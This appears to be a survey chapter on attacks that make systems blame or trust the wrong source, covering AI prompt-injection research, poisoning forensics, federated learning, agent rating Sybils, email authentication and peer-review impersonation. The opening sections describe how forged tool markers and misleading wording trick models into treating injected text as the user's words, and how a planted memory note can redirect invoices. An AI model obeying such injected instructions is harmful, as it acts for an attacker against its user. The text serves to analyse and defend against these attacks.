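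Models differ in which cues they follow. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given passage had come from a tool, misleading wording fooled GPT-5.4 more often than false markers did. Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled by false markers but almost never by wording alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a similar effect of style inside the models. Measurements of a model's internal activity classified text in the model's own style as its own at a level of 85–98%, even when the text was labelled as tool output.

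Training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, against one kind of forgery gave it little protection from the other. Both kinds completely fooled the model before training. Edelman and colleagues trained one version to resist misleading wording and another to resist false markers. Each did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. But the first version reached at most 36.2% accuracy against false markers and did not improve against imitations of Qwen's own format, and the second did not improve against misleading wording. The researchers did not report a version trained on both.

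A tiny model trained from scratch suggests why. At first, it identified the sender by the wording. After training against misleading wording, it relied on markers instead, but did not distinguish real markers from imitations. A developer who tested only misleading wording would have concluded that the training had worked.

Other researchers have changed the input format to mark the sender more clearly. One design adds a signal for the sender's role to every token, another leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages, and a third gives each role a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that all three reportedly made models more resistant to injected instructions, but that nobody had tested them on forged markers. An attacker can't change the signal on each token by typing text, but the model could still learn to ignore that signal and rely on the wording.

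The researchers' own defence compares the software's record of who sent each message with how the model treats it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model is treating each token as tool output. If the probe indicates that the model is treating part of a web page as the user's words, the software raises an alarm. The training conversations were made of random tokens and included no attacks, yet the probe separated forged messages from clean ones almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on real attacks. Asking the model who had sent each passage also worked at first, but it failed when the forged message included an instruction to say that everything came from a tool. One model's answers then exposed almost none of the forgeries, and another's only a quarter. The probe still caught these, but it can't detect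 a malicious instruction that isn't disguised as coming from someone else.

It also depends on the software having the right label, which is less certain when an assistant keeps notes between conversations. Suppose a stranger sends an email saying that the user wants all invoices sent to a new address, and the assistant saves this as a note about the user's preferences. A week later, the software loads the note into a new conversation and labels it as the assistant's own record. That label is correct, so the probe finds no mismatch, even though the instruction came from the stranger. The same can happen when a company database stores text copied from a public web page. To catch such cases, the system would have to save the original sender with the text and restore that label each time the model reads it.

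## Experiments: making a learning system punish an innocent party

An attacker who wants someone else punished needs the system to detect the bad input and attribute it to the wrong source. Experiments on this come mainly from research on network security, malware detection, federated learning and tools that trace a model's faults to its training data.

### Network filters that learn what to block

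A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Filters can stop a worm if they know its signature, which in this field means a sequence of bytes that appears in every copy (and has nothing to do with digital signatures). Analysts used to write these by hand, which took hours. Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, described a system that writes them automatically:

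1. A monitor watches the connections coming into a network. If an outside address fails to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses, the monitor marks it as a scanner, because many worms find their victims by trying addresses at random.
2. For the next 24 hours, the monitor puts everything that address sends over successful connections into a pool of suspicious traffic.
3. When the pool is large enough, the monitor looks for the byte sequences that recur most often and issues them as signatures for filters to block.

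Fast detection requires judging addresses on little evidence. Kim and Karp simulated a worm outbreak with 63 monitors. When one failed connection was enough to mark an address as a scanner, the fastest monitor took about 4,000 seconds to collect five copies of the worm. When the monitors also shared suspected addresses, this fell to about 1,500 seconds. With a stricter threshold and no sharing, no monitor had five copies after 10,000 seconds.

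The sender of an internet packet fills in its return address and can forge it. Kim and Karp warned that because many networks block known scanners, attackers can get someone else blocked by sending scans that appear to come from them. Forged scans could also put an innocent host's traffic into Autograph's suspicious pool. This problem is worse when monitors share addresses, because one monitor's mistake reaches all the others. Forged scans could also overload the channel the monitors use for sharing.

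The remedy they proposed uses the exchange that opens every ordinary internet connection. When a request arrives for an unused internal address, the monitor replies as if a computer were there and includes a number that the other side has to acknowledge. The monitor counts the sender's address as a scanner only after a correct acknowledgement. If the return address was forged, the reply goes to the innocent host at that address, which rejects or ignores it because it never requested a connection. The forger doesn't see the number and so can't acknowledge it. A real scanner could also withhold the acknowledgement, but it has to complete a connection before it can deliver a worm, and doing so identifies it.

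This check is a form of source authentication without keys. It confirms that the sender can receive messages at the address it gave, which stops a distant forger but not one who has taken over the innocent computer or can read its traffic. Kim and Karp did not test the check, though they noted that another group had independently proposed it.

An attacker can also get legitimate traffic blocked without forging any address. Kim and Karp foresaw that attackers might feed harmless traffic to systems like theirs, and Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok demonstrated the danger in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). The attacker first behaves suspiciously, then sends many messages containing text that also appears in legitimate requests. The system issues that text as a signature, and the filter blocks ordinary users. The handshake check doesn't help, because the system correctly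 identifies the sender as suspicious but wrongly treats whatever that sender repeats as harmful.

A system can compare each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match, but Chung and Mok argued in a follow-up, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), that this safeguard isn't enough. Normal traffic changes, so a stored sample can't include what legitimate users will send next month, and it may miss rare but important requests. In their analysis and experiments, attacks that exploited these gaps would have blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the three large websites they studied.

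### Harmless apps labelled as malware

Malware detectors can learn from mislabelled training data to flag harmless apps. Developers of Android detectors usually collect harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through dozens of antivirus engines. They label an app as malware if enough engines flag it. The engines often match files against previously seen ones, so they can flag an app that does no harm.

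Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, called the resulting attack label spoofing. The label in question is the answer attached to a training example, "malicious" or "harmless", and the attacker gets the antivirus engines to write it:

1. The attacker adds a tiny file that antivirus engines already recognise as malicious to a harmless app. The app still works as before.
2. The attacker uploads the altered app to VirusTotal, where the engines flag it.
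3. Developers download the app, label it as malware and add it to their training data.
4. Before training, a program summarises each app as a list of features, and the standard programs ignore the part of the app that contains the added file. The detector therefore sees the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

The researchers tested the first two steps on the real website. They uploaded 160 altered apps, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. To check that the added file was responsible, they also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these. They labelled the 160 uploads as research and later had VirusTotal delete them.

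The researchers simulated the remaining steps to avoid contaminating other people's data. They trained five detectors on three kinds of features from about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious. They first measured general damage by mislabelling harmless apps chosen at random. When they mislabelled 328 apps, or 1% of the training data, one neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%. The abstract describes this level of poisoning as denial of service, but the other four detectors lost less than 4 percentage points. These figures are for detectors set to flag only 0.1% of harmless apps. When the detectors were set to flag 1%, none lost more than about 2 points.

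Framing one particular app took far less data. The researchers added five slightly different copies of TikTok's features, labelled as malware, to the training data. These copies made up 0.015% of the total. The researchers then checked whether the detectors flagged the genuine, unmodified TikTok.

| Detector | Flagged TikTok when set to 1% false alarms | Flagged TikTok when set to 0.1% false alarms |
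|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest, first feature set | 100% | 90% |
| Random forest, second feature set | 100% | 80% |

Without the copies, none of the detectors flagged the app. Their accuracy on other apps changed little, so a general test would probably not have revealed the attack.

The allowed false alarm rate made a large difference. With about 4,150 harmless apps in the test data, a rate of 1% allows about 42 to be flagged, and a rate of 0.1% allows about four. At the 0.1% rate, the boosted trees did not flag TikTok with five copies, but flagged it half the time with 50 and every time with 500. The linear classifier never flagged it, even with 1,000 copies.

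Lan and colleagues tried one defence, which removes a training example if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. It failed against 100 copies of TikTok at the 1% setting, because the copies were one another's nearest neighbours and all had the same false label. At the stricter setting it stopped one of the random forests from flagging TikTok, but the share of real malware that detector caught fell from 63% to 15%. The defence might do better against five copies, since each would have only four others nearby, but the researchers did not test this.

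The targeted attack was a simulation on one app, and the copies existed only as lists of features. Nobody has shown that real copies would reach a commercial detector's training data in time to affect it. The attack also leaves evidence, because altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep a list of signatures from legitimate apps. Someone building a training set could likewise leave out any app called "TikTok" that TikTok's owner had not signed. This would protect well-known apps better than apps from small developers whose signatures are not on any list.

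The victim in this experiment is the app's maker, who loses users because someone else copied the app. Online sellers face a similar risk, and a rival used fake reviews to frame one Amazon seller.

### Shared penalties in federated learning

A federated server can't easily identify which client caused a problem if it also protects clients' privacy. A server can sometimes reconstruct a client's private data from its model update. Secure aggregation prevents this by masking each update so that the server can recover only the total. The server can then detect that a round of training went badly, but not which client was responsible.

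Assumpcao and Villas (2024), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, describe a scheme called FPP that penalises every client that trained in a rejected round. Each client starts with a reputation weight of 1, and clients with higher weights are more likely to take part in later rounds. After each round, a sample of clients measures the new model's loss on their own data and reports it. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the new model and multiplies the weight of every client that trained in the round by 0.85. Otherwise it multiplies their weights by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.

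Suppose the last approved model had a loss of 0.80, so the limit is 1.00. An attacker, M, trains in a round with five honest clients, and the loss rises to 1.30.

| | M | Honest client A | Honest client B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Round 1: M trains with A, B and three others, and the round fails | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Round 2: A trains without M, and the round succeeds | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
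| Round 3: M trains with B and four others, and the round fails | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Rounds 4 and 5: B trains without M, and both rounds succeed | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After round 3, the server's records don't distinguish B from the attacker. B recovers only because its later rounds go well. If M attacks every time, its weight drops to about 0.05 after 18 failed rounds. Assumpcao and Villas saw this pattern in their experiments with one attacker and 11 honest clients, six of whom trained in each round. The attacker's weight settled at around 0.05, and the honest clients' weights stayed at 0.85 or above. The model reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attack.

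The rule relies on honest clients taking part mostly in successful rounds. One success slightly more than cancels one failure, so a client's weight tends to fall if more than about 53% of its rounds fail. If M could also submit updates in A's name, every round in which A took part would fail, and A's weight would fall as fast as M's. Secure aggregation would hide the difference between A's genuine updates and the forged ones.

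An attacker may not need to send a bad update, because the server does not check the losses that clients report. Suppose nine clients test a good model, as in the experiments, and eight correctly report a loss of 0.80. If the ninth reports 2.7, the average is 1.01, which is over the limit. The server discards the good model and penalises all six clients who trained it. The false reporter is not penalised unless it was one of those six. This follows from the published rule, but Assumpcao and Villas tested only attackers who corrupted their updates.

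Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning*, had earlier proposed a different way to hide individual updates. Clients pair up and swap a random half of their updates before sending them to the server. The server compares each mixed update with the typical update in that round and raises or lowers the sender's reputation accordingly. An honest client loses reputation if its partner gave it a poisoned half.

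To correct for this, the scheme has a second set of reputations, in which each client privately rates its partners. The server sends each client the score of its mixed update, and the client uses it to adjust its partner's rating. Clients refuse to swap with partners they rate poorly, so an attacker should eventually run out of honest partners.

Jebreel and colleagues described three attacks on the scheme. In two of them, the attacker sends bad data to its partner and to the server. The scheme handled both well in experiments where 20% of the clients were attackers. On a standard image task, for example, attackers who added random noise reduced accuracy only from 80.8% to about 79.5%.

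In the remaining strategy, the attacker gives its partners poisoned halves but sends the server a good update, to gain reputation while discrediting honest partners. Jebreel and colleagues argue that private opinions would stop this too, because the victims would learn to avoid the attacker. They did not test this strategy in their experiments.

The argument explains how the poisoning would end, but not how the victims would recover in the meantime. An honest client can't form a poor opinion of an attacker until that attacker has harmed it at least once. The server never receives these private opinions, so the attacker keeps its good reputation with the server. The server ignores updates from roughly the quarter of clients with the lowest reputations, because attackers are assumed to be among them. If the attackers have good reputations, that quarter consists entirely of honest clients.

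### Tracing a fault to its data

Instead of judging sources while training is under way, an operator can wait until the model makes a harmful mistake and then look for the data that caused it. This is called traceback. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed the first such tool for data poisoning in neural networks. It starts with one wrong answer that an attacker has caused, and works by elimination:

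1. For each training example, the tool estimates how the model's parameters would change if the model had not learned from it.
2. It sorts the examples into two groups with similar effects.
3. It adjusts the model to forget one group, then checks the wrong answer again. If the model is at least as confident in that answer as before, the group is innocent and the tool sets it aside.
4. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't find another innocent group.

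The tool examines groups of examples because a single poisoned example usually has too little effect to measure. In one test, the model's loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. They measured precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the tool flagged. The lowest precision was 98.4% and the lowest recall was 96.8%. Defences they adapted for the same purpose did much worse on the harder attacks. When one was used to trace a backdoor in a malware detector, only 2.1% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

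Even a very precise tool can wrongly flag data from many innocent sources if the dataset is large. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, a tenth of the data was poisoned and the tool's precision was 99.1%, so it wrongly flagged about 1,150 pictures. If each came from a different photographer, an operator who banned everyone with a flagged picture would ban that many innocent people. It would be safer to act against a source only when a large share of its data was flagged.

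The researchers also tested four ways to evade the tool:

- Making poisoned examples look more like ordinary ones weakened the attack long before it confused the tool. In a test on face recognition, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision was still 95.9%.
- Adding harmless examples to fill the gap between the poisoned and ordinary data had a similar effect. With 10,000 of these, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and precision was 94.1%.
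- Splitting the poison into two distant groups didn't work well, because examples with the same purpose still had similar effects on the model. In the same face recognition test, precision and recall stayed at about 97% or above.
- Combining two backdoors in one input also failed, and precision and recall remained above 98.4%.

All four are meant to hide the guilty data. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might instead design a wrong answer that the tool would wrongly attribute to an innocent provider, which they called a false flag attack. They thought this would be harder, since the attacker would need access to the training data, and left it for future work. They did test wrong answers unrelated to poisoning, including ordinary mistakes and inputs an attacker had altered to fool a clean model, and the tool classified all of them correctly.

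### Newer tools and the reports they rely on

In federated learning, the server has no training examples to examine, so Jia, Fang and colleagues trace faults to clients in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024). The server saves the model and every client's update at certain points in training. After an attack, it calculates how far each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

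This score alone would incriminate some honest clients. Suppose a backdoor makes the model identify trucks as birds. A client whose pictures are mostly of birds will also have pushed the model towards answering "bird" by training on its own data. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score for the same answer with an unrelated input, such as random noise. The honest client's updates push the model towards "bird" for both inputs, while the attacker's mainly affect the chosen input. The tool groups clients with similar pairs of scores and flags as attackers the groups whose second score is low relative to the first.

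Jia and colleagues proved that the scores separate honest from malicious clients under certain assumptions, including that every client takes part in each saved round. They acknowledged that these assumptions may not hold in practice, but reported that the tool traced attackers accurately on five datasets. They also found that Shan and colleagues' tool performed worse when the training data was unbalanced, even outside federated learning.

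The tool works only if someone has correctly identified an attack. It flags a suspicious group as attackers if the group's ratio of second score to first is no higher than the ratio for all suspicious groups together. The group with the lowest ratio always meets this test, so the tool flags at least one group whenever any look suspicious. If someone reports an ordinary mistake as an attack, the tool could therefore flag honest clients. Jia and colleagues describe how to adapt it to check first whether poisoning caused the error, and skipping that check is a considerable risk.

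The tool also needs each client's individual update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. An operator who uses FPP to protect clients' privacy therefore can't use the tool to identify the guilty member of a failed round. *UTrace* (2024) addresses how to trace poison in private collaborative learning.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces insecure suggestions from code-completion models to the training files responsible. Companies that train these models rarely keep the records that other tracing tools need, so this tool uses only the training files and the insecure suggestion. A language model describes what makes the suggestion unsafe. The tool then searches for training files with similar code, and the language model checks each one for the same unsafe behaviour. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false accusations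 across ten kinds of attack.

However, this method looks for resemblance and doesn't test whether a file influenced the model. It could plausibly implicate a careless programmer who made the same security mistake as the attacker. False accusations also matter more when poisoned files are rare. The main experiments had 80,000 clean files and typically 20 poisoned ones, so a false positive rate of 0.025% would mean falsely flagging as many clean files as there were poisoned ones.

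Gao and colleagues describe other tools for systems that look up documents before answering. These tools trace a wrong answer to the poisoned text the system retrieved, which narrows the search to the documents used for that answer.

Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad suggestions honestly, as they note earlier work on tracing does, and explicitly exclude false-flag reports. But a report is also input from a source, and someone who wants to harm a rival has a reason to forge one. A user could submit an unsafe suggestion that the model never made, written to resemble a rival's code, and the tool would search the training data for it as usual. If the company kept logs of the model's suggestions, it could prevent this by checking them before starting a search.

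### When the trace is right and the name is wrong

Even a perfect tracing tool identifies only the data that caused a fault, so the operator has to look up the source label to find out who supplied it. If the attacker forged that label, the trace leads to an innocent source, and the tool's high precision score makes the false accusation more convincing.

Suppose a tool finds all 300 poisoned pictures in a dataset and flags no clean ones. The dataset's index shows that they all came from one photographer's website, but the photographer let the domain expire two years ago, and the attacker bought it and replaced the pictures. An operator who bans the photographer would punish the wrong person. The evaluations described above would still count the tool's result as a complete success, because they check whether the accused data or client was malicious and do not test whether the recorded name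 was correct.

Errors in the two steps add up. If 99% of the accused examples are poisoned, but a tenth of those carry an innocent source's name, about 11% of the accusations are against innocent sources. Improving the tool can remove only about one of those percentage points, because the other ten come from the false names.

Shan and colleagues wrote that an operator can assign responsibility only if the records of where data came from are accurate and tamper-resistant, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision. They regarded keeping such records as an open problem.

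### Diverting payment

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Researchers have also proposed using it to pay the people who supplied the data, which would give suppliers a reason to make their data look more influential than it is.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways a data supplier could inflate the estimate of how much its data contributed to a model. In the first attack, the supplier knows what kind of data the model uses and trains similar models to work out which small changes to its own data will raise the estimate. In the second, the supplier only needs to be able to query the model, and exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples more credit. On image and text tasks, the first attack increased the supplier's payment by at least 200%, and the second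 increased it by 185% to 643%.

If the payments come from a fixed budget, honest suppliers bear the cost. Suppose ten suppliers would each receive $1,000 from a $10,000 fund. If one of them triples its own payment to $3,000, the other nine receive about $778 each, although their data is as useful as before.

The suppliers in these experiments changed their own data and sent it under their own names, so source authentication would not have stopped them. Authentication would help against a simpler fraud, in which someone replaces a valuable supplier's name with their own in the dataset's records. In that case, the attribution method would value the data correctly, but the payment would go to the wrong person.

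## Field evidence: measurements of deployed systems and reported incidents

Anyone can read every transaction on a public blockchain and trace money between accounts, so researchers can look for Sybil attacks in real use without an operator's help. In January 2026, developers launched ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents, on the public blockchain Ethereum. These agents are programs that can carry out tasks and make payments without supervision. Each agent gets an entry in a public registry, and clients can post ratings of it for others to consult.

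Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every agent rating posted on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found about 155,000 ratings from fewer than 3,800 reviewer accounts. The registry's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. The rule applies to accounts, so an owner can get round it by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent. On each network, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

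### Reviewers with the same funder

The researchers looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's money came from:

1. Posting a rating costs a small fee in the network's own currency. A new account is empty, so another account usually has to send it some currency. The researchers identified this first funder for each reviewer.
2. They looked up the funder's own first funder, and so on back to the start of the chain.
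3. They grouped reviewers whose chains started at the same account, even if the reviewers were on different networks, and flagged them as Sybils.

They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) because they regarded these as shared infrastructure. They then deleted all the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what remained of each agent's reputation.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
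|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some agents had ratings from both flagged and other reviewers. On Ethereum, deleting the flagged ratings lowered these agents' scores by a median of 11 points, so the flagged reviewers had been inflating those scores. The effect was larger for agents that offered a working service, the ones a client might hire.

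On BSC, the deletion raised scores by a median of 9.1 points. One group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings on that network, and 73% of those ratings gave a score of 70. The group may have lowered scores without intending to harm any agent, since a stream of automatic 70s would lower the score of any agent that other reviewers had rated at 90.

Deliberate sabotage would be cheap. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. A client can avoid relying on sabotaged averages by choosing which reviewers to count,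 but then needs some way to tell which are honest.

### False positives in the funding test

Two accounts can receive their first money from the same source without having the same owner, as when two strangers buy currency at the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts. Xiong and colleagues say they excluded smart contracts, but in their description of the method they don't mention excluding exchanges or give an error rate. Following the chain of funders back to its start makes the problem worse, because one exchange near the start can join many unrelated people into a single group.

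Companies that set up accounts for their customers could have the same effect. The researchers found that an account linked to one platform had received 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses. If such a platform also paid its customers' first fees, the test would flag those customers as one party.

In the largest groups, the accounts' behaviour supports the flags, because they reused the same scores and descriptive tags as they worked through long lists of agents. On Base, 80 accounts each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them made no transactions afterwards. But the operator had funded these accounts through a smart contract, and the funding test excludes such funding to prevent some false accusations, so the test alone would have missed these Sybils.

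A reviewer can also be correctly flagged without being dishonest. For example, a company that checks whether agents are online might post its results from several accounts. These shouldn't count as independent opinions, but the results could still be accurate. The percentages in the table therefore better represent the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt than the share who committed fraud.

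The researchers recommend capping the combined influence of all reviewers with the same funder. If the cap treated an exchange as one funder, it would also penalize the exchange's honest customers, who would have to share a single allowance with any attacker who used the same exchange.

### How email checks a sender

Email is the longest-running large test of sender authentication. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that email's original design had no way to authenticate senders. When spam grew in the 1990s, administrators built filters and blocklists, then argued about who could put a sender on a list and what a listed sender could do about it.

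A criminal who forges a company's email address can send its customers false invoices or password notices. This can also harm the company, because a filter that judges domains by their past mail may count the forgeries against the company's domain, and some receiving systems send notices about undeliverable mail to the forged return address.

Three standards now work together to prevent this:

1. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiver checks that the message came from one of them.
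2. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
3. SPF and DKIM can both succeed for a domain other than the one the reader sees in the "From" line. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) therefore requires that at least one of them succeed for a domain that matches it.
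4. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. It can express no preference, ask receivers to treat failures as suspicious ("quarantine"), or ask them to reject failures. Receivers can send the owner reports on mail that uses the domain.

The Internet Engineering Task Force moved DMARC onto its formal standards track on 20 May 2026 (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026). *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the new specification, includes a principle that would prevent many misdirected penalties. A message that fails the DMARC check should not affect the named domain's reputation, because it did not necessarily come from that domain. When a message passes, the receiver can safely credit or blame the domain for it.

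Outsiders can't easily check whether receivers follow this principle. Large email providers run their filters on private data and, as *Agentic AI* notes, don't tell senders why they blocked a message.

### When honest mail fails

Authentication can also cause misdirected penalties. Suppose Ann's employer publishes a policy of "reject", and she writes to a mailing list. The list's server forwards her message to Bob, usually with small changes that break the signature. The server isn't on the employer's SPF list, so both checks fail and Bob's email provider rejects the message. The list software may then treat Bob's address as no longer working and unsubscribe him, even though neither he nor Ann did anything wrong.

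Herr and Levine cite a documented case of this under an older policy scheme. The new standard forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy, but they doubt the rule will change much, because few receivers take such precautions in practice. Mailing lists solved the problem themselves by replacing the author's address in the "From" line, often with the list's own, so the messages now pass but the address no longer shows directly who wrote them.

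### Adoption and enforcement

The protection depends on domain owners publishing a policy, and many still don't. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) gives figures for October 2017. The later counts in the table come from email security companies: DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* (2026), EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* and Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*.

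| Date | Domains counted | Publish a DMARC record | Ask for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 1 million most visited | 4.6% | 0.6% (rejection only) |
| February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| Early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% |

The three figures from 2026 differ mainly because popular domains are more likely to have a record, so the differences don't show growth during the year. EasyDMARC's earlier counts show the trend better. The share of its top 1.8 million domains with a valid record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Chenard also found that a fifth of the domains with a record gave no address for reports, so their owners miss the main source of information about who is using their name.

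Mandates seem to make a large difference to DMARC adoption. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) estimates, based on a vendor's 2024 study, that about 12% of government domains in Chile, where DMARC is only recommended, have adopted it. It puts adoption at over 95% in countries that require DMARC for government domains. In private industry, *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) found in March 2026 that 60% of 129 French maritime organisations had no enforced policy.

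Large receivers can also require authentication. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication. Since February 2024, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, and enforcement became stricter in November 2025. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites a Google figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

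These figures show that senders respond to requirements, but they don't measure how much forgery the requirements prevented. The number of unauthenticated messages falls both when Gmail blocks a forger and when an honest company first sets up SPF.

### Spammers who pass the checks

A spammer can register a domain, publish the right records for it and pass every check. Herr and Levine say that a pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, not that the message is safe. DMARC also doesn't cover domains that look similar to a well-known one, or a false name displayed beside a genuine address.

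*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined DMARC authentication results in a dataset of billions of emails that organisations received up to 2021. Of the phishing emails, 10.4% passed DMARC, while fewer than half of the clean emails did. A filter that accepted only emails that passed would have let in a tenth of the phishing and rejected more than half of the clean emails. The 10.4% may include messages from hijacked accounts as well as from domains that spammers own. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognise phishing, the authentication results were its least useful features.

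Honest senders have probably become better at authenticating their email since 2021, but recent figures conflict. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that 46% of 450 million analyzed emails failed DMARC. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives a pass rate of 89%. The two figures probably cover different kinds of mail.

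As more honest mail passes authentication, a failure becomes stronger evidence of forgery. Spammers can always authenticate a new domain, so a pass does not become stronger evidence of honesty. But a pass lets the filter keep a separate record for each domain, so a spammer's messages count against the spammer's own domain.

### A seller framed with good reviews

In *Prime and Punishment* (Dzieza, 2018), a report for The Verge, Amazon sellers describe using the site's rules against each other. The main case is Zac Plansky, whose company had six employees and sold millions of dollars' worth of weapons accessories. One August morning, he found that his rifle scopes had received 16 five-star reviews overnight. The scopes normally got about one review a day, and many of the new reviews described a different scope. Plansky reported them to Amazon, and most disappeared within days.

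Two weeks later, Amazon accused him by email of manipulating reviews, according to Newser's *Forget the police Amazon court is the one to fear*. Neatorama's *Amazon Court* (2018) adds that the company froze his account and shut down his listings.

Cynthia Stine, a consultant who helps suspended sellers, told Dzieza that she had seen the trick before. As Amazon became stricter about fake reviews, some sellers realised that they could gain more by buying fake reviews for a competitor's products than for their own, and the tactic worked better the more obvious the fakes were.

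Amazon was right that the reviews were fake but wrong to assume that the seller they praised had bought them. Authenticating the reviewers would not have corrected this error, because it would have shown who wrote the reviews but not who paid for them. Plansky's prompt report was some evidence of his innocence, though a guilty seller could file the same report as cover.

The appeal process made the error harder to correct. Stine told Dzieza that the only way back from a suspension was to "confess and repent", even for sellers who thought they had done nothing wrong, because Amazon disliked finger-pointing. According to Longreads's summary of the same report, guilt is often the only plea that leads to reinstatement. Innocent sellers therefore often had to accept a false record to be reinstated.

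These facts come from a journalist's interviews with a seller and a consultant, both of whom had reasons to criticise Amazon. The interviews show that sellers knew of the tactic and why it could work, but not how many suspensions it caused. They date from 2018, and Amazon may have changed its procedures since.

### False reviewers at AI conferences

Scientific conferences rely on volunteers to judge submitted papers. Large AI conferences accept only about 15–25% of submissions. They have to assign thousands of reviewers within days, so they recruit many through online forms. Shah, Bok and two colleagues (2025) describe in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* how some researchers used these forms to review their own papers. Three of the four work for OpenReview, the nonprofit platform that handles reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences, and the fourth sits on its board.

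The platform's staff found 94 false profiles in investigations from February to April 2024 and in April 2025. The method worked as follows:

1. A dishonest researcher signed up as a reviewer under a real colleague's name, listing that person's employer and publications but giving an email address that the impostor controlled.
2. The organisers checked the listed publications and accepted the reviewer as qualified.
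3. The impostor volunteered for their own paper, or adjusted the false profile so that the conference's matching software would consider it a good fit.
4. The software assigned the paper, and the impostor wrote a favourable review.

Some researchers created several false profiles to improve their chances. Others worked with a partner, and each praised the other's papers. Many conferences copy their reviewer lists from year to year, so they could automatically invite an impostor back.

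All 94 profiles had passed an email check, in which the account holder clicked a link that the platform sent to the address. Of the addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and two used the domains of defunct colleges. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so someone with access to a university's email system could create one that resembled a professor's name.

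DMARC would not have caught the university addresses either. It checks only the domain after the @ sign, so mail from a false professor's address at a real university passes.

The direct victims were honest authors, whose papers competed with ones that had a friendly reviewer. The conference's records also attributed the biased reviews to the people whose names the impostors used, so a conference that punished reviewers by name alone could have banned the wrong person. Shah and colleagues don't report that this happened. They say that dishonest researchers can be banned from publishing or reported to their employers, but they don't say what happened to the papers that the 94 profiles reviewed.

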